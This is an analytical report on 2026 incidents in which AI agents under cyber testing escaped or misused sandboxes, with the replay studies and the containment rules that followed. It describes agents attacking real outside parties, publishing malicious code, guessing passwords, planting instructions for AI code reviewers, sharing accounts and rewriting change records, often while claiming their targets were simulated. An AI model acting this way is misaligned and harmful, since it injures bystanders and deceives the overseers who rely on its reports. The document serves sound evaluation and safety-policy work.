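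| Isolation defeated | Contact with a public chatbot, September | OpenAI, in training | To carry out a search task, which OpenAI had set up to use a stored copy of the web | OpenAI's monitoring, within 15 minutes |
| Isolation misconfigured | Four incidents with Claude models, the earliest in January | Anthropic, in environments built by Irregular | That it was in a simulation without internet access; nothing about which systems were in scope | Anthropic, in reviews in July and August |
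| Isolation misconfigured | Break-in at a website, reported to OpenAI in July | Irregular, for OpenAI | That it had no internet access | Irregular, which told OpenAI |
| Internet access granted on purpose | Attack on an open source project, July | AISI | Which simulated networks were in scope; nothing about how it could use the internet | A GitHub user outside the test, and AISI's security monitoring |

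OpenAI's September case is the hardest to classify. It belongs with the Hugging Face case because a barrier was in force and the agent had to find a way around it. It also resembles the Irregular incidents, since a gap in a filter is a kind of configuration error, but in those incidents the models had been told they had no internet connection when they did.

These distinctions matter because a remedy for one failure may not prevent another. Checking the settings would not have prevented OpenAI's July incident, because OpenAI had already tested and validated the sandbox, and its models got out through a flaw that nobody knew about. Since a tested sandbox may still have unknown flaws, an evaluator needs a second barrier between the sandbox and the internet, and a dependable way to stop the run. It can also search for flaws itself. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to have the model under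 test try to break out, offline and under close human supervision, before the evaluation begins.

Stronger barriers would have made no difference in Irregular's environments, where agents could already reach the internet. The remedy there is a routine check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, including any machine the agent is expected to break into, and that the fictional company's name does not belong to a real one. Anthropic's new guidance is also to phrase limits in the prompt as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and avoid claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the environment is misconfigured, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the agent a reason to treat real systems as part of the test.

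Neither remedy fits a test like AISI's. The agent did not break out of its virtual machines, and a check for unintended connections would have found only the one that AISI had opened. When an evaluator grants internet access, it has to decide how much the agent needs, tell the agent what it may do with that access, and monitor how the agent uses it. Monitoring is harder than in an offline test, where any outside contact is a sign that something has gone wrong and a simple rule can end the run. Once some contact is allowed, the monitor has to distinguish between an agent downloading a tool from GitHub and one attacking a project there, and both may begin with the same connection.

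## How much of the fault lay with the models, and how much with the tests?

A missing or broken barrier explains only how an agent could reach a stranger's server. The organisations involved have offered two explanations for why the agents attacked what they found there. The first is that the agents did what the exercise asked, and the people running it had given them false or incomplete information. The second is that the agents had enough evidence that real people were involved and carried on anyway. That would be a failure of alignment, meaning that the models did not reliably act as intended or respect the limits on their task.

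In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the tests. It called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", as quoted in noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). Anthropic based this on Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude regularly described the internet as a simulation. By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming both its operational security and its models, and on 9 September it withdrew the July interpretation. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

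AISI had less to retract because it had already accepted in August that its own design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree", as The Record reported. OpenAI described its models' actions in the Hugging Face incident as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Some commentators suspected that developers were staging "rogue" AI for publicity or to shape regulation. The security expert Bruce Schneier rejected this in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), saying it made no sense for the companies to set their models up to fail.

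Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. But a model that stopped at the first sign of a real company would also have done little harm, even in the faulty environment. The fault therefore cannot be divided between models and tests into shares that add up to 100%. Experiments can answer the narrower question of whether the models behaved better with better information.

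### Where better instructions would have helped

The best evidence for blaming the test comes from Anthropic's internal research model. Anthropic replayed the run in which the model's target shut down, adding a command for ending the task if the environment failed and a promise of no penalty for using it. The model then gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. When Anthropic replayed the run from a later point, when the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. Information also affected Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

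AISI's test had a similar gap. In the system prompt that Järviniemi and colleagues published, AISI told the agent not to give up if its first approach failed, but did not mention any way to report a broken task.

In 10 runs, AISI's prompt mistakenly ruled out the intended way in. These runs count against the model as well as the test, because Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route anyway in 7 of them, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The route lay inside the simulated network, so nobody outside was at risk, but the model usually ignored a clear limit in the prompt when that limit kept it from reaching the flag.

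### What Mythos 5 did with evidence

Anthropic studied the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. It showed each result from that run in isolation to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the real internet, but it rarely did so during this task.

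Anthropic then edited the transcript at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. When Anthropic added signs that the system was real, the model wrote that the system might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It went ahead with the plan in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. When the transcript stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model did not upload the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

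Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tools picked up a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools sometimes produce false descriptions. Anthropic had already reported in the Mythos 5 system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks, that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals and seemed aware that it was crossing a line.

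### Replaying the attack on the maintainer

Järviniemi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the most serious run in AISI's test. A model can only work with a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task it periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers produced such a summary at the point when Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. The model's own version called the maintainers "personas", which the researchers changed to "people". They then applied up to 16 further edits, each adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or removing a detail that had misled the model. One edit described the link to the exercise as a coincidence of names, and another warned of consequences for real people.

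The researchers gave the model each edited summary, then either let it resume the task or asked it a direct question, such as whether the attack would harm a real person. When the model resumed the task, a simulator generated fake results for its commands, so nothing reached the internet.

After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every replay, although the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. They then added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK" and described the maintainers there as real and outside the exercise. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

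That result shows that the instruction had a large effect but was unreliable. With only 25 replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. The summary was also contradictory, because even the fully edited version listed the attack among the next steps. As the researchers note, testers would usually put such a limit in the prompt, where a model might take it more seriously. Still, an agent with contradictory notes about attacking an outside party should hold off, and Mythos 5 failed to do so in three of the 25 replays.

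Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The six were Anthropic's Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The finding depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

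The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from the comparison because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results. All the replays also came from a single transcript, in which Mythos 5 had already started the attack. The replays therefore measure how readily a model continues that attack, but provide little evidence of how readily it would start one.

### Motivated reasoning and momentum

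The researchers attribute this to motivated reasoning, in which a model settles on whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was based on a file in the project with instructions for Claude. Mythos 5 took the file as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, but human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. Another argument was that the exercise must have a solution, so this route must be part of it, which assumes what the model needed to show.

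All the bad arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the errors. As its attack went on, it became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated. But when the researchers had another model grade the new evidence in those 25 replays, it found that the evidence pointed to a real maintainer in 18.

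The pattern is convincing, but its cause is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. Anthropic, which has access to the training data, found examples of biased reasoning there but no single root cause. The rate did not rise during training, which counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis.

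Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's report, examined the original runs separately. Anthropic proposed that the model persisted partly because of "momentum", meaning that it takes its notes and earlier actions as a sign that its current path has already been approved (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*). Anthropic's September experiments, which inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, fit this idea. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had come three turns earlier.

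Momentum could also explain why models' actions differ from their answers to direct questions. A direct question interrupts the task, whereas a resumed task continues from notes full of details about the attack. This explanation would not make the behaviour less dangerous, because long tasks always leave notes and earlier actions for the model to continue from.

Anthropic considered the AISI case about as serious as the PyPI incident, XenoSpectrum reports. It was milder in one respect, because Mythos 5 had tried permitted methods first. Anthropic also found troubling behaviour in the other eight runs with unsanctioned actions. In six of them, the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI code reviewers. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarises the model's conduct as "severe overreach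 and dishonesty". In September, Anthropic had said that Claude did not coordinate with other agents or try to conceal evidence in the company's own incidents. In AISI's test, however, agents shared accounts and one rewrote the record of its changes.

### Eight models in 100 new scenarios

AISI also tested whether models would start such an attack in other settings. Järviniemi and colleagues used an automated system to create 100 simulated cyber challenges. In each, the model received a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded how far the model went towards a supply-chain attack on an outside party, from investigating that party to trying to deliver malicious code.

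| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
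| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models scored zero, but GPT-5.5's score is much less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might attack. OpenAI's later models did attack more often. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported this increase, based on tests before GPT-6 Astra's public release. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

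GPT-6 Astra's figure is the hardest to interpret. In 89% of its runs, the model correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it might behave differently on the real internet. Its attacks still broke the rules of the challenge, whether or not the victims existed.

Anthropic simulated a challenge whose only solution lay out of scope, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 1% or less in AISI's scenarios. The two teams used different scenarios and counted different actions, so neither set of rates predicts what the models would do in another test. But both teams found that Mythos 5 behaved the worst of the models they compared.

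### Better training or better guessing

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often in AISI's scenarios than Mythos 5 did. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models simply recognised that they were being tested.

A model's suspicions about a test can distort the results in opposite directions. The model may attack more readily than it would in reality if it suspects that the systems around it are fake, but behave better than it otherwise would if it suspects that the exercise is meant to see whether it misbehaves.

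AISI has good reason to be cautious. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models' reasoning did so much more often. Opus 5.5 generally did not attack once its reasoning had mentioned such a test. Anthropic has some direct evidence that training helps. When it added more alignment exercises to a model's training, the model showed less biased reasoning on an evaluation it had not been trained on. This makes it plausible that training reduced attacks, but doesn't establish how much of the drop came from it.

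Both explanations may be partly right. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 rarely started attacks in AISI's 100 scenarios, but in the replays they often continued an attack they had inherited, so training has not removed the problem. Good behaviour that depends on recognising an alignment test gives evaluators little protection, because a cyber evaluation is designed to measure hacking skill and may not look like an alignment test.

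### How far a written limit can be relied on

Evaluators should still write the scope down, because in the replays an explicit ban stopped most attacks. A way to abandon a broken task would also have helped, at least with Anthropic's research model.

A written limit can lose its influence during a run. If a reminder loses more than half its effect within three turns, a sentence at the top of the prompt may do little after a thousand actions, and the PyPI run contained 1,881. Repeating the limit might help, though Mythos 5 also attacked a system that AISI's prompt had expressly placed off limits. A rule for cyber evaluations can reasonably require a written scope, but should not accept one as a substitute for containing the agent. AISI now also holds that the test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

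### Why "this is a simulation" does not settle responsibility

Mythos 5 said that its targets were simulated, and it may have been sincere, but it kept saying so against the evidence. It also attacked in cases where it acknowledged, when asked, that real people would suffer. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, so a model can attack without believing that its target is simulated. Models also show signs of this belief outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models did so in 0.76% of internal traffic from ordinary use. They recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says that nothing is real.

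A model's mistaken belief matters for diagnosing what went wrong. Anthropic and Irregular gave Claude false information about the internet connection, and they are responsible for that part of the failure. When a model keeps a mistaken belief despite strong evidence, the developer that trained it also bears some responsibility. However intent is treated in law, the belief does not excuse the evaluator, which could have checked whether the connection was live.

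## When may a tested agent use the internet, and under what controls?

As of early December 2026, the rules on internet access for tested agents depend mostly on who runs the test. AISI requires its teams to justify access for each evaluation. OpenAI bars live access while it trains its most capable models. Most published guidance from other bodies is advisory. Internet access may make a test more realistic, but it also gives the agent a way to reach people who have nothing to do with the test.

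### What a connection adds to a test

AISI said it opened the connection in July because agents needed to download tools and because a human attacker would also have internet access. An evaluator can meet most of the need for tools by storing them in the sandbox before the run, as long as it can predict which ones the agent will use. If it guesses wrong, the agent may fail for lack of a program that any attacker could download in a minute, and the score will understate what the model can do. Stored material also goes out of date, so a library built last month won't include a software flaw published last week.

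A simulated internet is more realistic. OpenAI used a stored copy of the web for the search task in its September training run. A stored copy lets a model look things up without contacting anyone, but it can't open an account for the agent or react to the agent's actions. An evaluator can build fake services that do, but this takes work, and the model may notice the simulation, as GPT-6 Astra usually did in AISI's simulated scenarios.

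Internet access can also distort an evaluation's results. An agent may find a published answer, and the evaluator will then score its searching as hacking skill. This is a realistic worry because AISI reported on 21 July, four days before its test began, that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The internet also changes between runs, so two agents given the same task on different days do not take quite the same test. In July the agents themselves changed it by leaving accounts and instructions that later agents picked up.

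AISI and OpenAI both explained why the July agents had internet access, but neither gave a figure for how much it changed their scores. AISI has methods for measuring this kind of effect, having studied larger token budgets in some detail. But the July test couldn't provide a figure, because AISI had opened the connection for all 122 runs and had no offline runs to compare them with. OpenAI wrote that the two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol were not necessary to complete the task, but that doesn't show how much ordinary downloads helped.

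To run the missing experiment, an evaluator would test one model on one range with an open connection, with stored tools only, and with no extra tools. This would take far more runs than usual. Claude Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 attempts at The Last Ones are compatible with a true success rate from about 31% to 83%. Reliably detecting a fall from 60% to 40% would require roughly 100 runs in each setting. At $50 a run, the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt at Zero Energy, comparing two settings would cost $10,000 or somewhat more, which is small compared with the work of building such a range. An evaluator could start by comparing stored tools with no extra tools, since that requires no live connection.

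The claim that agents need the open internet for an accurate measurement is plausible, but nobody has yet run a test to quantify it. It is therefore a weak reason to accept a known risk to outside parties.

### The rules before July 2026

AISI allowed open internet access as standard in its cyber tests but applied fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the agents with the most practice at breaking into computers had the least restricted access.

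AISI had worked on containment before the incident. It published a sandboxing toolkit in August 2025 and a benchmark in March 2026 that measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. In April it described an agent that worked out, from inside a sandbox, which organisation was running it. On 7 July, less than three weeks before the incident, it published an account of an exercise in which its engineers used advanced models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform. These projects dealt with agents breaking out, learning about their surroundings or exploiting faults in the platform, rather than misusing a connection they had permission to use. AISI's sandboxing guidelines recommended fitting the sandbox to the design of each evaluation, but that advice does not tell a team when to refuse internet access.

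International guidance was no help on internet access. The international network's best practice document appeared on 23 July, two days before AISI's test began, and concentrated on sound measurement. Developers usually intended to keep cyber agents offline, but did not adequately check that they were.

### AISI's pause and the conditions for resuming

AISI stopped all related evaluations on 28 July and then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It committed that, before resuming those tests, it would tighten controls on internet access, put real-time monitoring in place, and reassess how it designs evaluations and their environments.

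On 1 October, AISI announced that it had made the changes and could resume most evaluation activity. It described this as the first phase of the work, which several of its teams had carried out with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's technical authority on cyber security. AISI both set the conditions and judged whether it had met them.

The pause lasted about nine weeks, but AISI still published its simulated supply-chain tests of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. Those tests put no real project at risk. AISI again disabled the models' cyber safeguards for its November tests, so it has kept one of the two permissive conditions from July and changed its policy on the other.

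Under the new policy, a team must justify internet access, which was previously the default. This is probably the most useful change AISI made, because it forces someone to ask why the agent needs the connection. But the August post announcing the policy left open what counts as a good enough justification and who decides. A team under pressure to test a model before release could easily persuade itself that a realistic test requires the internet.

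### What each control does

**Network blocks** limit where an agent's traffic can go. The safest starting point is to block everything, then permit particular destinations for stated reasons. Alspach (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that some security experts want to go further and test the most capable models in "air-gapped" environments, which have no outside network connection. Most external evaluators can't do this completely, because the model runs on the developer's computers and evaluators reach it over a network. But they can isolate the machine that runs the agent's commands and keep the connection to the model outside that machine.

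Several barriers are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If two barriers each fail in one run out of 100 and the failures are unrelated, both will fail together in about one run out of 10,000. If a single configuration error can disable both, the figure returns to about one in 100. An agent searching for weaknesses also makes joint failure more likely, because it doesn't run into failures at random. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI therefore put controls at different levels. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company limits the files, tools and network resources a model can use inside the sandbox, separates workloads with virtual machines, and cuts its training clusters off from the internet at the network and cloud level.

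A list of permitted destinations is too coarse a control for cyber evaluations. An agent would go to GitHub for many security tools, but the July agent also attacked a project there. The agent's ability to open accounts, submit code and write to people on the site harmed outsiders or could have harmed them. An evaluator can remove that ability by having its own staff fetch the tools and copy them into the sandbox, so that the agent can use them without connecting to GitHub.

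**Live monitoring** is meant to catch what the blocks miss, and it protects outside parties only if it can stop the run in time. OpenAI's central system, the Control Room, tracks the models running in its research infrastructure and can halt their output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The systems that run the models enforce the halt directly, 凤凰网 reports, so the company no longer depends on each research team to build a working off switch. A breakdown of the Control Room during frontier research also triggers the halt. In September, by contrast, the automatic shutdown had failed.

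However, the 35 seconds are counted from the shutdown order, and someone or something must notice the problem before that order is given. In AISI's July test, noticing it took days. A faster shutdown would have done little for the open source maintainer while nobody was watching. Anthropic's new control acts earlier. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, an article on a compliance vendor's website, describes a classifier that looks for signs that a model is aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape, or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier can block the action before it takes effect, end the task and alert a human reviewer.

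Such a monitor may also end legitimate runs, because agents in a cyber evaluation are meant to probe systems and the monitor has to distinguish probes of the target from probes of the containment around it. AISI acknowledges in its *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. Monitoring is therefore a poor reason to leave open a connection that the test doesn't need.

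**Checks before the run** establish whether the environment matches what the evaluator believes it to be. Irregular's environments did not. A check is out of date once someone changes a setting. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually test its own defences by trying to reach the real internet, break through sandbox limits, and contact other agents from which they are supposed to be isolated. Testing for contact between agents is worth copying, because agents pooled their findings in both the Hugging Face incident and AISI's test. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends a drill in which operators test the emergency shutdown and make sure they can isolate systems.

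**An explicit scope** defines what the agent may do and gives the monitor rules to enforce. AISI's July prompts identified the networks to attack and some systems that were off limits. One prompt, which Schneier on Security quotes, told agents where to install new software packages but not what to do on the internet. A better prompt would name the permitted sites, rule out creating accounts, publishing code or contacting people, and explain how to report a task that seems broken. An agent may ignore all of this, as the replays of the July attack showed. The scope is still worth writing because a reviewer or an automated monitor can't identify an unsanctioned action until someone has decided which actions are sanctioned.

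**Proof that a task is solvable** removes one reason for an agent to look beyond the intended route. AISI is adding checks that each task has a correct description and a working solution by that route. These checks are of little use unless they run with the same prompt, tools and network rules that the agent will get, since the July fault was in the prompt. Evaluators also have to repeat them after tightening network controls, because a task that was solvable with a downloaded tool may be impossible without it.

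The check works poorly for some ranges. Zero Energy has no planted way in, so before any model had solved it, evaluators had no intended route to verify, and an agent stuck there couldn't tell whether the task was hard or impossible. For open-ended ranges like this, evaluators have to rely more on containment and on giving the agent an acceptable way to give up.

### Who requires what

The Australian Signals Directorate published the fullest public guidance on test environments, *Securing AI testing environments*, on 12 November 2026. It is written for organisations that test AI in cyber security work, and focuses on tests where agents can run code or reach networks, or where the tester has reduced the model's safeguards. It covers the sandbox and the rest of the testing "harness", meaning the tools, monitoring and workflows around the model. The agency advises testers to work out in advance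 how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also advises them to limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke. Such credentials limit the damage if an agent leaks or finds a password. The agency covers agents in everyday use separately.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, has a wider subject. It followed the British prime minister's commitment in September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely. AISI wants to develop practices with industry that could later inform formal technical standards, and says it is not seeking to mandate requirements. This makes sense for an institute that depends on developers' cooperation, but it also means the paper can't compel a developer or contractor to do anything.

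OpenAI announced on 4 August that Irregular, whose environments were behind several of the incidents, would contribute a white paper on containment and on running cyber evaluations securely. OpenAI said it would take part. Because Irregular made the mistakes, its paper could be unusually informative if it explains how the misconfiguration went unnoticed for so long, rather than just giving general advice to isolate the sandbox.

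OpenAI's rules on internet access are the strictest, at least on paper, and were adopted in stages. In August it paused work in which its most capable models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company then reviewed each workload before letting it restart, with the tightest controls on its Astra models and other cyber-related work. On 28 September, eight days after the training run that reached a public chatbot, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported the ban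 on live internet access on 23 October.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* brought these measures together on 18 November in a framework covering research, internal use and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, after concluding that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI presents the ban as the responsible choice given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, so it could relax the ban later.

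But the ban concerns training. For tests that outside partners run, OpenAI promised in August to review how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, assesses requests for internet access, isolates tests, handles credentials, monitors runs and decides when to stop them. These are the right subjects, and they matter more to an institute like AISI than the training rule does, but OpenAI has so far promised only to review them.

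After its July disclosures, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its pre-release models and briefly paused its internal ones. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Some were still on hold at the start of September, awaiting manual review or better monitoring tools. Anthropic has since resumed external testing with the new classifier in place, according to Captain Compliance.

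| Rules or guidance | What they ask for | Whom they bind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's own policy, August to October 2026 | A justification for internet access; fine-grained network controls; live monitoring; checks that tasks are solvable | AISI's own tests, as internal policy |
| Australian Signals Directorate, *Securing AI testing environments*, November 2026 | Analysis of how agents could misuse access; limited permissions; short-lived credentials; tested shutdown; no sole reliance on prompts or model safeguards | Nobody; it is guidance |
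| International network's best practice document, announced by AISI, July 2026 | Sound and comparable measurement; containment is not among the listed contents | Nobody; it is guidance |
| AISI's paper on technical best practice, October 2026 | Joint work with industry on practices that could inform standards | Nobody; AISI disclaims any mandate |
| Irregular's white paper, promised in August 2026 | Best practices for containment and secure cyber evaluations | Nobody |
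| OpenAI's rules, October and November 2026 | No live internet in frontier training; automatic pause if a model reaches it; halt within 35 seconds; monitoring of internal tool use | OpenAI's own work |
| Anthropic's controls, 2026 | A real-time classifier that can block and end a task; limits phrased as instructions; supervised break-out attempts before partners' tests | Anthropic's own tests, and partners that accept its terms |

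The table's last column contains few binding rules. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and that AISI is not a regulator. The ten gaps it identifies include insufficient controls on containment and on the use of models inside companies before release. Unless an evaluator has bound itself or accepted obligations in a contract with a testing partner, it could ignore every document in the table without breaching an enforceable duty under any of them. It might still break general laws on hacking or data protection if its agent reached a real system.

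### A request to download tools

Suppose a government institute wants to test a pre-release model on a simulated company network, with the cyber classifiers switched off. The evaluation team asks for a live internet connection so the agent can download security tools. No published rule covers all of this case, but the existing rules can be combined into a workable procedure.

AISI's policy requires the team to justify the connection, so the first question is what the connection is for. In this case, the team needs it to get files. If the team can list the tools in advance, it can install them before the run and has no justification for a live connection. The July agents already had the tools that professional testers use, so a team asking for more should be able to say what is missing.

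The team may be unable to list every tool in advance, partly because it wants to learn which ones the agent chooses. In that case, the Australian guidance would have the team consider how the agent might misuse internet access. The sites that host the tools also host other people's projects and accounts, and with the classifiers off, the developer's usual filter won't stop misuse. This is a strong reason to refuse an open connection. The team can instead put a large store of packages inside the sandbox and let the agent request anything else. A staff member reviews each request, fetches the file and copies it in. The agent has to wait for these files, which a human attacker wouldn't, but the team can still see which tools it chooses.

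Before the run, a tester completes the task by the intended route with only the stored tools. Someone else confirms that no machine in the range, including those the agent is meant to break into, can reach the internet. In the prompt, the team tells the agent not to use the internet and how to report a fault. The team also sets up live monitoring, agrees on what will end the run, and practises the shutdown. Because the test is sealed, the team can treat any outside contact as a reason to stop.

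The Australian Signals Directorate addresses its guidance mainly to the senior leaders who authorise such tests, including chief information security officers and chief information officers. Following that approach, the institute's chief information security officer should approve or refuse the network arrangement, rather than the head of the evaluation, who wants the result. The developer also has a say, because it controls access to the model and the lowered safeguards. Under the review OpenAI promised, it would also assess a partner's request for internet access. The officer should record the decision and the reasons for it, so that the next team can't treat it as a standing permission.

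On these facts, the decision is to refuse the live connection and approve the sealed test with stored tools. The team should also log every tool the agent requested but did not get. If the agent requested few missing tools, the sealed environment probably did little to distort the measurement. If it failed repeatedly because it lacked particular tools, the team can add them and rerun the test. Either way, the institute will have some of the evidence on how access affects scores that nobody had in July.

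Live internet access could be justified for a test of how an agent uses live information, such as whether it can exploit a flaw within hours of its publication. The team would still have to explain why a copy of the relevant pages, saved that morning, would not be enough.

### The cost to small evaluators

Much of the cost of these controls is the same whether an organisation runs five tests a year or 500. AISI needed several teams, help from the NCSC and about nine weeks to finish its first phase. Watching all of the worst July run, one of 122, would have taken five eight-hour shifts. A small nonprofit or university group might reasonably conclude that it can no longer afford to test dangerous capabilities. Testing would then fall to the developers, their larger contractors and a few governments, and the public would have fewer independent checks on what the companies report.

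Evaluators may also have only a few days to test a model, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, so they can't wait until the model arrives to start a security review.

AISI's free software and documentation spare a small evaluator much of the engineering work, but they don't provide staff to respond to alarms overnight. Its Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026, documents the institute's evaluation systems and links to the code where it is open source. The intended users include single researchers running a first evaluation, who can adopt individual components. AISI has also released open source tools for building sandboxes and examining transcripts. Approving an environment once and reusing it, with a short check before each run, would help evaluators meet tight deadlines.

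Most of the expensive controls are needed only when agents have live internet access. An evaluator that keeps its agents offline still has to secure the sandbox and confirm that it is sealed, but it can end a run automatically at the first outside contact. It doesn't need people to continuously judge whether an agent's conduct on a public website is acceptable. For a small group, an offline default with stored tools is therefore both cheaper and safer, though it gives up some realism of unknown value.

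The rules can also vary with the risk. The Australian guidance focuses on higher-risk testing, and OpenAI applies its strictest controls to its most capable cyber models. A university group testing an older public model with its safeguards on does not need the same controls as an institute testing an unreleased model without safeguards. Small evaluators could share a secured environment, but sharing can spread the effects of a single error. In the Irregular cases, one contractor's mistake exposed outsiders to two developers' models.

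So the objection is a reasonable argument against requiring every evaluator to keep staff on watch around the clock. It is a much weaker argument against requiring a sealed environment, a written scope and a working way to stop the run. An evaluator that runs a test without these because it can't afford them leaves outsiders to deal with the agent, as the maintainer had to in July without knowing that there was a test.

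## What do testing partners agree with each other, and what do they leave open?

A trusted testing partner promises the developer secrecy and security in return for early models and disabled safeguards. These agreements are only partly public. The UK government publishes its memoranda with developers, but they are short statements of intent. Irregular's contracts to test models for Anthropic and OpenAI are secret, as are the detailed terms of AISI's tests. Outsiders must therefore infer, largely from past failures, which partner had to check an internet connection.

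### What each side gives

In its early account of its methods, AISI listed what an evaluator needs from a developer. It wanted access to the model the public would get and to a helpful-only version, along with the ability to turn safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task). It also wanted regular conversations with the company's testers before and during the test, because an evaluator new to a model can easily miss some of what it can do, and the people who built it know where to look for it.

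Evaluators also need time. AISI's scheme allowed one to two weeks for a standard evaluation with some manual work, and several weeks for the most thorough kind. Under that scheme, AISI's four days with GPT-6.2 Astra would have been enough only for light, automated tests, although AISI designs its evaluations in advance so it can run them as soon as a model arrives.

Access to a model's reasoning is less settled. Reasoning can help explain why an agent attacked an outside party, which a list of its commands often can't. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by AISI's director, describes a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint work on chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. But none of the UK's published memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind includes a commitment to give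 AISI the reasoning of the models it tests.

In return, the evaluator protects the developer's confidential information. AISI gives separate code names to each company and each pre-release exercise, and it shares information only with named staff who need it. It also wants a guarantee that the developer will not log its tests. A developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them, even by accident, and that model's scores on the tests would then mean little.

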